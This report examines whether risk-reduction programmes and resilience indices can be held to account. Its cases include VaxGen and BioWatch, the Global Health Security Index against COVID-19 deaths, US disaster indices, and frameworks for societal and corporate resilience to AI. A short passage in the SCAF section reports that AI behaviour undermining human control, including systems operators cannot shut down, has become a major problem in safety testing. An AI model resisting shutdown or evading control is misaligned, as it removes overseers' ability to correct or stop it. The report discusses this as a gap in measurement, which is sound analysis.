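In November 2004 the US government ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, for $877.5 million (GAO gives both figures). It was the first and largest award under Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion programme to buy medicines and vaccines against biological weapons and similar threats. The contract required VaxGen to start a clinical trial by 18 December 2006. Regulators refused to let the trial begin because the vaccine was not stable enough, and the government cancelled the contract the day after the deadline, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006).

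The milestone allowed the government to discover the failure and act on it about two years after signing, but a sensible buyer could have seen the problem sooner. In *Project Bioshield* (2007), GAO blamed the government for awarding the contract while VaxGen was still at an early stage and had not solved many critical manufacturing problems. The contract also required 25 million doses within two years, which would have been unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. A clear target can therefore cause a programme to be judged a failure when a slower version of it might have succeeded.

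BioWatch, a US system for detecting airborne biological attacks, is as threat-specific as Project BioShield but had no comparable target. The Department of Homeland Security began deploying it in 2003, and according to Texas Public Radio it cost $87 million in 2014. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that the department had never set technical performance requirements, such as how small a release the system had to detect. The department had tested the system, but without requirements nobody could say whether it had passed.

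The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reported that the department defended BioWatch by citing computer simulations and releases of biological agents inside sealed chambers. GAO thought these were not enough to support conclusions about whether BioWatch would detect an attack. A senior official also argued that bioterrorism remained a threat and that BioWatch was the only system of its kind, but neither point shows that it works.

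BioWatch produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, about one a month. The department had no requirement to judge this number against, so it could not say whether it was too high. It cancelled a planned replacement in April 2014, according to the National Academies, and kept using the existing system.

Comparing the two programmes suggests that a clear target makes failure visible sooner. VaxGen's failure came to light within two years, whereas 12 years after BioWatch's launch its auditors still could not establish whether it worked. Two cases cannot prove the link, and a vaccine contract is easier to specify than a network of detectors. But the department could still have set BioWatch a clear target, such as detecting a stated amount of a stated agent in nine out of ten trials, and paid an outside laboratory to run the trials.

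### Threats that change or never arrive

A programme can meet every milestone and still protect nobody, because the threat it was built for may never arrive. If VaxGen had delivered all 75 million doses on time, it would have fulfilled its contract, but the doses would have prevented no anthrax deaths unless someone attacked with anthrax. The absence of an attack would not make the vaccine a waste of money, just as fire insurance is not wasted on a house that never burns down. But meeting the milestones would not show whether the vaccine was worth buying, and attacks are too rare for later events to settle the question.

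The threat may also change while the programme keeps to its plan. The surveys of Russian scientists made sense when the main worry was that a fairly small number of experts might sell their skills. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If AI does give novices some of those skills, a programme that kept every Russian expert at home would still meet its targets but would address a smaller part of the problem.

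The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers based most of the flaws they planted on ones people had already found. This was a reasonable way to make a fair test, but the results are weaker evidence of how well systems can find kinds of flaw that nobody has yet thought to look for.

Suppose a funder has to choose between a vaccine that would prevent 80 percent of the harm from one airborne pathogen and cleaner indoor air that would prevent 20 percent of the harm from any airborne pathogen. If the two cost the same, the vaccine is the better choice only if its target accounts for more than a quarter of the expected harm from all airborne pathogens. The vaccine would have much clearer milestones, such as trial dates and numbers of doses, but these would not show whether the pathogen's share is above a quarter.

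### Is it narrowness that makes milestones clear?

The table lists a target for each main programme and the step it reached between spending and reduced risk.

| Programme | Target | Result | What the target measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | No cases by December 1976 | Last natural case in October 1977 | Outcome |
| Nunn–Lugar | 1,288 missiles destroyed by 2018 | 926 by May 2013 | Output, close to the outcome |
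| Operation Warp Speed | 300 million doses, the first by January 2021 | 63.7 million released by the end of January 2021 | Output |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 63 planted flaws to find and fix | 54 found, 43 fixed | Output, under test conditions |
| VaxGen | Clinical trial started by 18 December 2006 | Missed, contract cancelled | Activity needed for the output |
| BioWatch | None for detection | Unknown | Nothing |

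Only the smallpox campaign had a target for reducing harm. In the other cases, someone still has to argue that the output reduced risk. That argument is strong for a vaccine that has passed its trials or a missile that has been destroyed, and weaker for a software fix that a hospital may not have installed. A funder who prefers threat-specific programmes because their success is easier to demonstrate is usually getting better proof of delivery, but not necessarily of lower risk.

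Proof of delivery is still useful. A programme that has delivered nothing cannot have reduced risk, so a funder who sees a missed milestone can stop paying or change the plan. The US preparedness grants often lacked even proof of delivery.

A narrow focus does not by itself produce clear milestones, as BioWatch shows. SecureBio's detection work is not limited to known pathogens, yet its grant has a baseline and a dated target. The programmes with the clearest milestones have something people can count and a point at which the work is finished. Narrow programmes have these more often, because listing all the missiles in a country is easier than listing all the ways its hospitals might fail.

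These few programmes are also unrepresentative. People remember the smallpox campaign partly because it worked, and they may have forgotten many narrow programmes that delivered nothing notable. The comparison within the Nunn–Lugar programme avoids this problem because the committee reviewed the narrow and broad work together. It suggests that broad programmes are harder to measure, but that funders can reduce the difficulty. The committee advised the department to agree on baselines, milestones and measures of success with each partner country at the outset, and to include exercises where appropriate.

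## Do resilience scores predict how well a society copes?

Nobody can count a country's resilience the way the Nunn–Lugar programme counted missiles, so funders who want a baseline for a broad programme can use a resilience index. They can then report progress if the score rises after they spend money.

Judging resilience spending by a score makes sense only if the score predicts how well a society copes. Researchers have compared scores with outcomes in the COVID-19 pandemic and in storms, floods and other disasters in the United States. For some scores, a higher score goes with modestly fewer deaths or smaller losses, but much of this link seems to come from how rich and well governed a place is. For others, a higher score goes with more deaths or larger losses.

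### How to build an index

A resilience index is a weighted sum of indicators, such as hospital beds per person or whether the government has published an emergency plan. Its makers choose the indicators, put them on a common scale, and decide how much weight each one gets.

A common way to rescale a measure is to give the lowest place 0 and the highest 100. If countries have between 1 and 13 hospital beds per 1,000 people, a country with 4 beds scores 25. If the country with 13 beds drops out and the next highest has 7, the same 4 beds score 50. If every country doubled its beds, every score would stay the same. Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016), in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, point out that relative scores cannot show an improvement that happens everywhere. A government that strengthened all its counties equally would therefore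 see no change in their scores.

Resilience scores also depend on how their categories are weighted. The Global Health Security Index scores countries' preparedness for epidemics in six categories. The table uses the 2019 category scores that Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) list in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. The two averages at the bottom were calculated for this report.

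| Category | Denmark | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the emergence or release of pathogens | 72.9 | 57.3 |
| Early detection and reporting | 86.0 | 92.1 |
| Rapid response | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Health system | 63.8 | 58.7 |
| Following international norms | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| Risk environment (political, social and other vulnerabilities) | 80.3 | 74.1 |
| **Average if all six count equally** | **70.7** | **69.7** |
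| **Average if response counts double** | **68.9** | **69.9** |

Denmark is a point ahead if the categories count equally, and South Korea is a point ahead if response counts double. (Denmark's published total was 70.4 and South Korea's was 70.2, so the makers must have used slightly unequal weights.) Either weighting can be reasonable, since someone who expects a fast-spreading virus might care most about response, while someone who worries about laboratory leaks might care most about prevention. The best way to choose between them would be to test which better predicts performance in real shocks, but Bakkensen and colleagues say that index makers rarely run such tests.

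### The index meets a pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They published it in October 2019, about two months before WHO heard of the first cases of COVID-19, so the pandemic was an early test of its scores. The result matters beyond health because one proposed framework for measuring resilience to AI borrows from the index.

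The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on 140 questions. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and countries scoring 66.7 or more were rated "most prepared". The top five were the United States (83.5), the United Kingdom (77.9), the Netherlands (75.6), Australia (75.5) and Canada (75.3).

Abbey and colleagues compared the index with how 36 mostly wealthy countries had fared against COVID-19 by 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of cases that had recovered, and averaged the four ranks. The correlation between this ranking and the index's was −0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link, so countries that ranked better on the index tended to do worse. On the averaged ranking, the United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom 35th and the Netherlands last. New Zealand came first,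 though it was only 35th in the world on the index.

This is weaker evidence against the index than it looks. Abbey and colleagues' measure of performance is itself an index of four equally weighted parts, one of which is mostly noise. Recovery rates ran from 0.35 percent in the Netherlands to 124 percent in New Zealand, which would have had more recoveries than cases. Differences that large probably reflect how countries kept records, not how well they treated patients. The study also compared countries on a single date, when some had passed their first peak and others had not.

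*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) used a simpler outcome, deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. It tested the index alongside WHO's Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment of a country's health defences that 96 countries had completed. The two scores were closely correlated (0.82), but countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation.

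Once Haider and colleagues allowed for other differences between countries, neither score had a detectable link with deaths. By contrast, the death rate was about 10 percent higher for each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over.

Countries rated as better prepared found their first COVID-19 case only slightly sooner. Among the 26 countries that had reported a case by 20 February 2020, the "most prepared" took a median of 26 days from the end of December and the "least prepared" took 27. The estimated risk of importing the virus from China by air travel explained far more, accounting for 63 percent of the variation in detection times when Nepal, an outlier, was excluded.

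However, those 26 countries could not include any that had cases and missed them, and only two of the 26 were in the "least prepared" group. An index that measured detection perfectly could have failed this test, because the countries with the worst detection were the most likely to be missing from the 26.

According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies comparing the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) with the scale of the COVID-19 epidemic concluded that the index had failed.

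### Why adjusting the death counts changes the answer

High-scoring countries look bad on raw COVID-19 death counts for two reasons that have little to do with preparedness. They tend to have older populations, and the disease was far more dangerous to older people. They also record a larger share of their deaths. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites a post-mortem study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures.

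Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times, instead of reported COVID-19 deaths. To correct for age, they calculated how many people would have died in each other country at the US COVID-19 death rate for each age, then divided that country's excess deaths by the result. A ratio above 1 means that a country did worse than the United States, given the ages of its people.

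Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and the reference death rates are 0.05 percent for people under 65 and 1 percent for people 65 and older.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
| Officially recorded COVID-19 deaths | 24,000 | 1,760 |
| Excess deaths | 24,000 | 17,600 |
| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 24,000 | 8,800 |
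| Excess deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The older country did almost 14 times worse than the younger one on official figures and about a third worse on excess deaths, but twice as well after adjusting for age. If the older country also has the higher preparedness score, a higher score would appear to go with a worse outcome on the first two measures and a better outcome on the third.

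Real countries followed a similar pattern. Ledesma and colleagues studied 183 of them for 2020 and 2021. Before they corrected for age, the correlation between the index and excess deaths per person was 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no link. After the correction it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. Among countries with similar income per person, each extra 5 points on the index went with an age-adjusted death ratio about 0.21 lower, a sizeable difference given the worldwide average of 1.79.

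Another cross-country study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compares countries of similar income 300 days after their first case. Each 10 percent increase in the index score was associated with a 3 percent higher reported death rate. After a correction for missing data, the death rate was 7 percent lower, and after a further correction for age it was 10 percent lower. Only the last result was statistically significant, by a narrow margin.

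The link between scores and deaths also depended on when it was measured. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no link, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). One likely reason is that the virus reached the best-connected countries first, which fits Haider and colleagues' finding about air travel. The results of a study from May 2020 therefore partly reflect how early each country got the virus.

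### How solid is the rescue?

Ledesma and colleagues found a link between the index and excess deaths in their main analysis, which used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre. The link disappeared when they used estimates from WHO or The Economist instead.

The estimates differ most where records are worst. In countries scoring below 40, the institute's figures were generally two to three times WHO's. For almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, all three groups had to model excess deaths because nobody had counted them. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two models probably rely more heavily on official COVID-19 counts, which are far too low in these countries. Their argument is sensible and may well be right, but the best evidence for the index still depends on modelled deaths in the countries with the lowest scores.

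Three of the eight researchers worked at NTI, one of the organisations behind the index, though they reported the unfavourable result in their summary. A news item on the GHS Index website described the study as finding that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacities had lower death rates than less prepared ones. A correlation of −0.39 is too weak to support that claim. The score accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in death rates between countries. If the data followed a normal distribution (they don't quite), only about 63 percent of the countries in the better-scoring half would also be in the half with lower mortality.

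*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. It compares deaths in each year of the pandemic with the country's own earlier trend. Across all 59, countries with higher resilience scores had lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was not clear afterwards.

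When Jang and colleagues separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the link between scores and mortality weakened, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. Advanced economies averaged about 58 on the index and emerging ones about 47, and the advanced economies also had fewer excess deaths early in the pandemic. Scores and mortality are therefore linked across all the countries even if the score does little to predict which of two similarly rich countries will do better. Jang and colleagues conclude that the scores are better read as markers of a country's general capacity than as predictors of mortality.

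Splitting 59 countries in two leaves small groups, in which a real but modest effect could easily go undetected. The sample also leans towards richer countries. Jang and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index, which its makers compiled after the pandemic had begun, so this is not strictly a test of a forecast, though Ledesma and colleagues, who also used the 2021 edition, got nearly identical results with the 2019 one. Still, general capacity is a natural explanation for the pattern. It would also explain a finding from before COVID-19 by New Zealand researchers, quoted on the public health site PHCC, that the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases fell by 4.8 percent for each 10-point rise in the index. Rich countries have fewer such deaths in any year, whether or not they have a pandemic plan.

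### Decisions and trust

The parts of the index that tracked deaths best were not ones most people would call preparedness. These are some of the correlations Ledesma and colleagues report between parts of the index and the age-adjusted ratio, before adjusting for income. A negative number means higher scores went with fewer deaths.

| Part of the index | Correlation with deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
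| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 |
| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Health system (whole category) | −0.29 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The risk environment category was also the only one that remained associated with lower deaths under all three estimates of excess mortality. It includes inequality, confidence in government and the quality of public administration, which would be hard to change with a preparedness grant.

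The low figure for exercises does not prove that they are useless, because the index relies on public documents. A country that rehearses in private gets no credit, and one that publishes a record of a poor exercise may get a lot. Still, a funder could not use these numbers to argue that exercises work.

The United States ranked first on the index, but its age-adjusted ratio was only 41st best among 57 high-income countries. It ranked 30th among them for risk environment, a weakness that its overall rank didn't reflect. Ledesma and colleagues blame the fragmented response, in which states set different rules, early regulations delayed the rollout of tests, and officials gave mixed messages. Iceland, New Zealand and Australia were among the four countries with the lowest ratios, and they credit New Zealand's leaders with acting quickly and winning public support. The index was compiled in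 2019, so it could record whether a country had laboratories and plans, but not whether its leaders would use them.

Resilience scores may be missing a measure of trust, though the evidence is mixed. Ledesma and colleagues say that earlier studies linked higher trust with a lighter burden from COVID-19. In their own data, after allowing for income, they found a clear link between deaths and confidence in government, but not between deaths and trust in medical advice. These are survey-like measures of related attitudes, and there is no obvious reason why only one should matter. So it would be premature to add a heavily weighted trust indicator to an index and expect the index to predict how well a society copes.

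All of these studies also test the index against only one virus. A pandemic that mainly killed children would change which countries looked vulnerable, and might change which parts of the index mattered.

### Scores for communities

Natural disasters are more frequent than pandemics, so they allow a better test. Bakkensen and colleagues compared five well-known US indices with disaster outcomes in ten southern states between 2000 and 2012. Their data include more than 67,000 cases of a disaster striking a county, with over $170 billion in direct property losses and 3,394 deaths.

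Three of the indices measure resilience, so a higher score should mean less harm. The other two measure social vulnerability, such as poverty or poor access to transport, so a higher score should mean more harm. Bakkensen and colleagues compared each index with property losses, deaths, and the number of federal disaster declarations in the county. They controlled for how often disasters struck in all three comparisons. They also controlled for the severity of the event and the value of what could be damaged when they looked at property losses, and for population density when they looked at the other two outcomes.

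| Index | Measures | Property losses | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Resilience Index for Communities (BRIC) | Resilience | Wrong direction | No clear link | Wrong direction |
| Community Disaster Resilience Index | Resilience | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Resilience Capacity Index | Resilience | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) | Vulnerability | As expected | No clear link | As expected |
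| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | Vulnerability | As expected | As expected, weakly | Wrong direction, weakly |

Four of the five indices therefore correctly predicted property losses, three predicted deaths and only one predicted disaster declarations. Bakkensen and colleagues acknowledge that declarations are the least reliable of the three outcomes, because politics affects who gets one.

BRIC's failure to predict losses is more troubling, because it has 36 carefully chosen indicators and researchers cite it widely. A county one standard deviation more "resilient" than average suffered about 9 percent more damage, by a calculation from the published figures. Higher scores went with more damage whether or not Bakkensen and colleagues allowed for the value of property. This check matters because BRIC tends to rate cities and coasts highly, and these have more to lose. Bakkensen and colleagues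 did not find an explanation.

The Community Disaster Resilience Index did best of the three resilience scores, but it also had the easiest test. It covers only 144 counties on or near the Gulf Coast, where its creators had already checked it against losses and deaths. Where it overlaps with BRIC, the two scores have a correlation of 0.81. Scores that agree this closely should not give opposite results for the same disasters, so some of the difference in their results probably comes from the areas and events that each one covers.

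Even when these scores get the direction right, they are weak predictors. The calculations for property losses accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of the variation, although they included the severity of the event as well as the index. An official who used one of these scores to predict the damage from next year's storm would usually be wrong.

Bakkensen and colleagues also stress that the outcomes they used mostly capture a disaster's initial harm. Resilience includes recovery, so a county that loses many houses but rebuilds them within a year might deserve a high score. They suggest grouping indicators by critical function, such as electricity or housing, and by stage of the disaster, so that each group can be tested against its own outcome. For example, the number of days schools stay closed could be used to test the recovery indicators.

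### What a score can support

Ledesma and colleagues write that the Global Health Security Index was meant as "an inventory of the resources and plans available within each nation", not as a predictive model. A health ministry can use such an inventory without knowing whether the total score predicts anything. For example, NTI's *The Africa Health Security Index* (2026) finds that African countries have made large gains in developing and deploying vaccines and other medical countermeasures, but that the two abilities are not well aligned, and it suggests investing in plans for extra staff. Bakkensen and colleagues similarly see indices mainly as a way to screen for problems that need a closer look.

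Readers can also use scores to compare what countries have put in, as long as they look at the categories as well as the total. New Zealand scored just 36.7 for early detection in 2019, which may have been a real weakness even though the country did very well against COVID-19. A gap like this is worth investigating, though it may not matter in the next shock.

A score has to meet a much higher standard if it is used to certify that a country is ready. In 2019 Switzerland scored 67.0 and was labeled "most prepared", while Germany scored 66.0 and was not. If detection had twice the weight of every other category, Switzerland would fall to 66.4 and Germany would rise to 69.0, and they would swap labels. A law or grant that depended on the label would therefore depend on a choice of weights that nobody has validated.

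Proving that a grant reduced risk is harder still. Suppose a grant raises a country's score by 5 points, and the country would lose 10,000 people in a pandemic if people of each age died at the US rate. We can't estimate the lives saved by multiplying 10,000 by Ledesma and colleagues' 0.21, which would give 2,100, because their figure comes from comparing different countries. It does not show what happens to one country when its score goes up, and the grant would probably have paid for plans and equipment, not for a more effective government.

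The score can also rise without any change in preparedness. Where an index relies on public documents, a government can gain points by publishing a plan it already had. NTI reports that scores rose by at least one point in 52 of 54 African countries after 2021 and presents this as improved capacity, which may be true of much of the rise but not necessarily all of it. A funder who pays for higher scores would also be paying for the publication of existing plans.

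## What measures of resilience to AI exist, and what do they show?

Funders have few ways to score resilience to AI in particular. Researchers have published one framework for describing how well a country could withstand harm from AI, and others have adapted it to companies. Governments more often look at indices of "AI readiness" or "AI preparedness", but most of these rate how easily a country could adopt AI, which differs from resilience to AI and is sometimes nearly its opposite.

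Four tests help to judge whether any of these measures could be used to hold resilience spending to account. The measure needs a baseline that shows where a country started and whether that was good enough. It should be sensitive to spending, meaning that it moves within a few years if the money is effective. It should resist gaming, so that nobody can raise it without improving resilience. And someone should have checked it against outcomes in a real shock.

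### A framework for countries

AI companies test what their models can do, but the harm a model causes also depends on where people use it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to describe the conditions in a country that affect this harm. A company might use the results to decide how readily its model should refuse risky requests, and a government might use them to decide where to invest.

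The framework, known as SCAF, has three categories. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that leave a society open to harm, such as poor health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources for absorbing a shock, responding to it and recovering in its immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that reduce the risk or prepare for it. Gandhi and colleagues worked through two threats and suggest these indicators, among others, for each.

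| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use, share of businesses that have suffered attacks | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Number of cybersecurity professionals, how widely organisations install security updates | Medical stockpiles, training for first responders |
| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future security staff, AI literacy | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term emergency planning |

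A few vulnerability indicators apply to both threats, including national income, tax revenue as a share of GDP, and the government's control of its territory.

The categories overlap. A shortage of hospital beds, for example, is a background condition that also limits how well a country copes with an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm a society would suffer if nobody responded, which would have separated the two cleanly, but they rejected this definition because it would be hard to put into practice.

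The data could come from questionnaires filled in by local officials or outside experts, from statistics gathered by researchers, or from a mixture of these. The choice matters a great deal for accountability, because some US states had to lower their own ratings for disaster housing after hurricanes.

Users of the framework could add the results up into a score or attach a label such as "high readiness", but Gandhi and colleagues did neither in their own trial. They therefore avoided arbitrary weights, like those that determine whether Denmark or South Korea looks better prepared for an epidemic. However, this also means that a funder cannot report progress as an increase in a single score.

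### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, partly because they expected good public data there. The table shows some of what they found.

| Category | Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average 4.6 |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more staff that had suffered cyberattacks | 30.5% | OECD average 19.5% |
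| Coping capacity | Software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |
| Coping capacity | Hospitals that had run chemical or biological training in the past year | 2 of 6 surveyed in Queensland | None |
| Adaptive capacity | Oversight of dangerous research and materials | 50% | 2nd in the world |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices | 15% | None |

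From data like these, they concluded that Australia may have room to improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening of chemical and biological purchases, its training for chemical and biological attacks, and its government's cybersecurity practices and workforce. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had not defined an ideal level of resilience or collected the same data for other countries.

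Many of their sources were rankings, which do not solve this problem. Australia ranked second in the world for oversight of dangerous research but scored only 50 percent, and it did not require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it. A minister could truthfully present this as a success or as a serious gap.

Sources also gave different impressions of Australia's cybersecurity. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put the country in the top tier, "role-modelling", of its cybersecurity index. In the same year, only 15 percent of Australian government bodies met the required practices. The index probably gives more credit for having laws and agencies, while the 15 percent figure measures what government bodies do. That makes the second figure far more useful for judging whether spending has worked.

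Some of the indicators are weak proxies. Australia's 1.8 million GitHub developers stand in for its cybersecurity professionals, but that is roughly one developer for every 15 Australians, and most of them presumably do not work in cybersecurity. The higher rate of cyberattacks on Australian businesses could mean that attackers target them more often, or that these businesses are better at detecting attacks.

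Gandhi and colleagues struggled to find up-to-date information. They relied on a 2019 article for the claim that Australia's military health command had run no chemical or biological course since 2012, so they could not tell whether the courses had resumed. Their entry for the 2018 national plan for such incidents includes a grade of B minus from the AI model Claude, measured against a NATO standard. Much of the biological data comes from the 2021 edition of the Global Health Security Index, whose total score was a weak guide to deaths from COVID-19.

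The trial therefore worked as a checklist of things to look into. Gandhi and colleagues claim little more for the framework, which they call a preliminary input to broader assessments.

They also left out loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They considered including it, but found the available definitions were not developed enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it. A country could still do well on every indicator and have no plan for an AI system that its operators cannot shut down. This gap looks larger now. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who led a statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, report that AI behaviour that undermines human control has become a major problem for safety testing.

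### A version for companies

Simons and colleagues reverse Gandhi and colleagues' framework by asking how a company's decisions make society more or less resilient, rather than treating society as the setting in which the company releases its models. They look at AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools.

In this version, a company increases vulnerability by deploying agents widely and letting them act without approval. It increases coping capacity if customers can halt an agent, review its actions and repair the damage, and adaptive capacity through measures such as outside safety testing and public incident reports. Half of the 16 indicators fall under adaptive capacity. Simons and colleagues derived most of the indicators from risk-management advice by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and added two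 to fill gaps in that advice.

They tried the indicators on Microsoft, which publishes an unusual amount about its AI governance. They reasoned that gaps there would be more informative than gaps at a company that publishes almost nothing. They searched 21 documents, including security blog posts and formal policies, for 306 keywords such as "kill switch" and "bug bounty". They read each match and kept the 142 excerpts that were relevant to an indicator.

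Microsoft's documents covered the indicators best where resilience helps to sell products. They describe in detail how customers can give each agent a verifiable identity, how Microsoft evaluates what agents can do, and which security tools it offers. Coverage was weakest where a commitment could cost money or invite blame:

- **Red lines.** Microsoft sorts dangerous capabilities into four levels of risk, but it promises only further review and mitigations for models at the critical level, and does not rule out releasing them.
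- **Remediation.** The documents generally use the word for fixing software, not for compensating people whom an agent has harmed.
- **Incident disclosure.** Microsoft states that no "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from AI malfunctions, which depends on what it counts as an incident-level event.

The number of excerpts is a poor guide to these strengths and weaknesses. Risk thresholds had 25 excerpts, more than any other indicator, even though the red lines were weak. Remediation had 15, the fourth most. Simons and colleagues suggest that future scorecards could rate companies on the share of recommended actions they cover. Such a scorecard would have to distinguish firm promises from discussion, or Microsoft would score highly for some of its softest commitments.

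All of this evidence comes from what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does. Simons and colleagues read public documents and did not inspect any systems. Microsoft may have an emergency shutdown procedure that it has never described in public, and its staff may not consistently apply the safeguards it does describe. Simons and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but they assume that an undisclosed measure is less likely to exist than a disclosed one. That assumption is fair when a company does not know that its disclosures are being counted. It would become less fair if a regulator or customer used the results, because the easiest way for a company to improve them would be to publish more. The difference between disclosure and practice matters less for incident reports, because other organisations can learn only from incidents they hear about.

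Simons and colleagues have not yet tested whether a second reader would sort the excerpts the same way. Such a test is needed because their discussion conflicts with their evidence table. In the discussion, they write that Microsoft's documents did not cover rapid intervention, but for that indicator the table lists both software for automatically containing security incidents and checks that stop risky actions by agents.

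There is also some risk of relabelling. One indicator covers tools that strengthen security beyond the company's own products, but much of the evidence for it is security products that Microsoft sells, such as Sentinel. These products may well make customers safer, but counting them as a contribution to society's resilience is generous because Microsoft would sell them anyway.

### Readiness to adopt AI

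The best-known national scores do not measure resilience to AI. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, which covers 174 countries, measures preparedness to adopt AI, according to the IMF. It averages scores for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation, and legal frameworks. Its indicators include fixed telephone lines, postal reliability, tariffs, and the number of science graduates.

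The difference between measures of adoption and measures of resilience is clearest when both use the same data. Gandhi and colleagues treat widespread internet use as a vulnerability, because a society that depends on digital services has more to lose in a cyberattack. The IMF treats it as a strength, because people need the internet to use AI. Both choices are reasonable, and as a result Australia's 97 percent internet use counts against it in the first framework and for it in the second.

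Levy Yeyati and the IMF disagree about what the IMF's index is for. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares several of these indices and describes the IMF's as having a "laser focus on resilience", citing social protection, flexible labour markets and adaptable regulation. The index includes such things but gives them little weight. Social protection, meaning the share of people covered by benefits such as pensions or unemployment insurance, is one of 11 indicators in one of the four parts, so it determines about 2 percent of the score. If coverage ranges from 0 to 100 percent across countries, a government that raised its own from 40 to 80 percent would improve its score by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though this is probably one of the best things it could do to help workers through a wave of job losses.

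By contrast, the part on legal frameworks has only two or three indicators, all from perception surveys. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* reports that this part is the main reason some countries score better than their economies would predict, and it advises governments to start with governance, for example by setting up an AI office as Rwanda did. An AI office may be a good idea, but it is not one of the IMF's indicators, so it would raise the score only by changing what survey respondents think of the government and its laws.

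The IMF recommends using the index to find areas for improvement rather than "for ranking purposes". The scores are for 2023, so they cannot reflect later spending on AI resilience.

The Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, comes a little closer because it has a part called Resilience. Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, summarises this part as how well a government can handle the social, economic and environmental problems that come with widespread AI adoption. But the index mainly measures governments' ability to use AI, and Levy Yeyati found that it had a correlation of 0.93 with the IMF's index. The two probably measure much the same thing, such as how capable and well connected a government is.

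Other indices differ far more. The average correlation among the first five that Levy Yeyati compared was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 when he added two on governance and responsible AI, including *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a count of research papers and a rating of government services measure different things. But the parts of the indices that cover innovation and research had an average correlation of only 0.58, although they were supposed to measure similar things. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, so a government could cite whichever index ranks it highest as evidence that it is ready.

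Levy Yeyati also warns that countries "invest for the index" by publishing strategies or setting up showcase institutions. This is plausible, but he shows more clearly that countries have an incentive to do this than that they actually do it. One of his examples is the United Arab Emirates hiring talented people to climb the innovation rankings, but a country might want talented people anyway. The Inter-American Development Bank's peer-reviewed version, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), makes the more cautious claim that flaws in the indices might encourage this behaviour.

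Egypt's results show other limits of these scores. The Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* reports that the country scored the maximum of 100 for policy capacity, level with the United Kingdom, but 57.5 overall. Further improvements to Egypt's policies therefore cannot raise its policy capacity score. Egypt also rose 14 places in a year with an overall gain of 1.9 points, which suggests that many countries have very similar scores and that small changes can look dramatic in the rankings.

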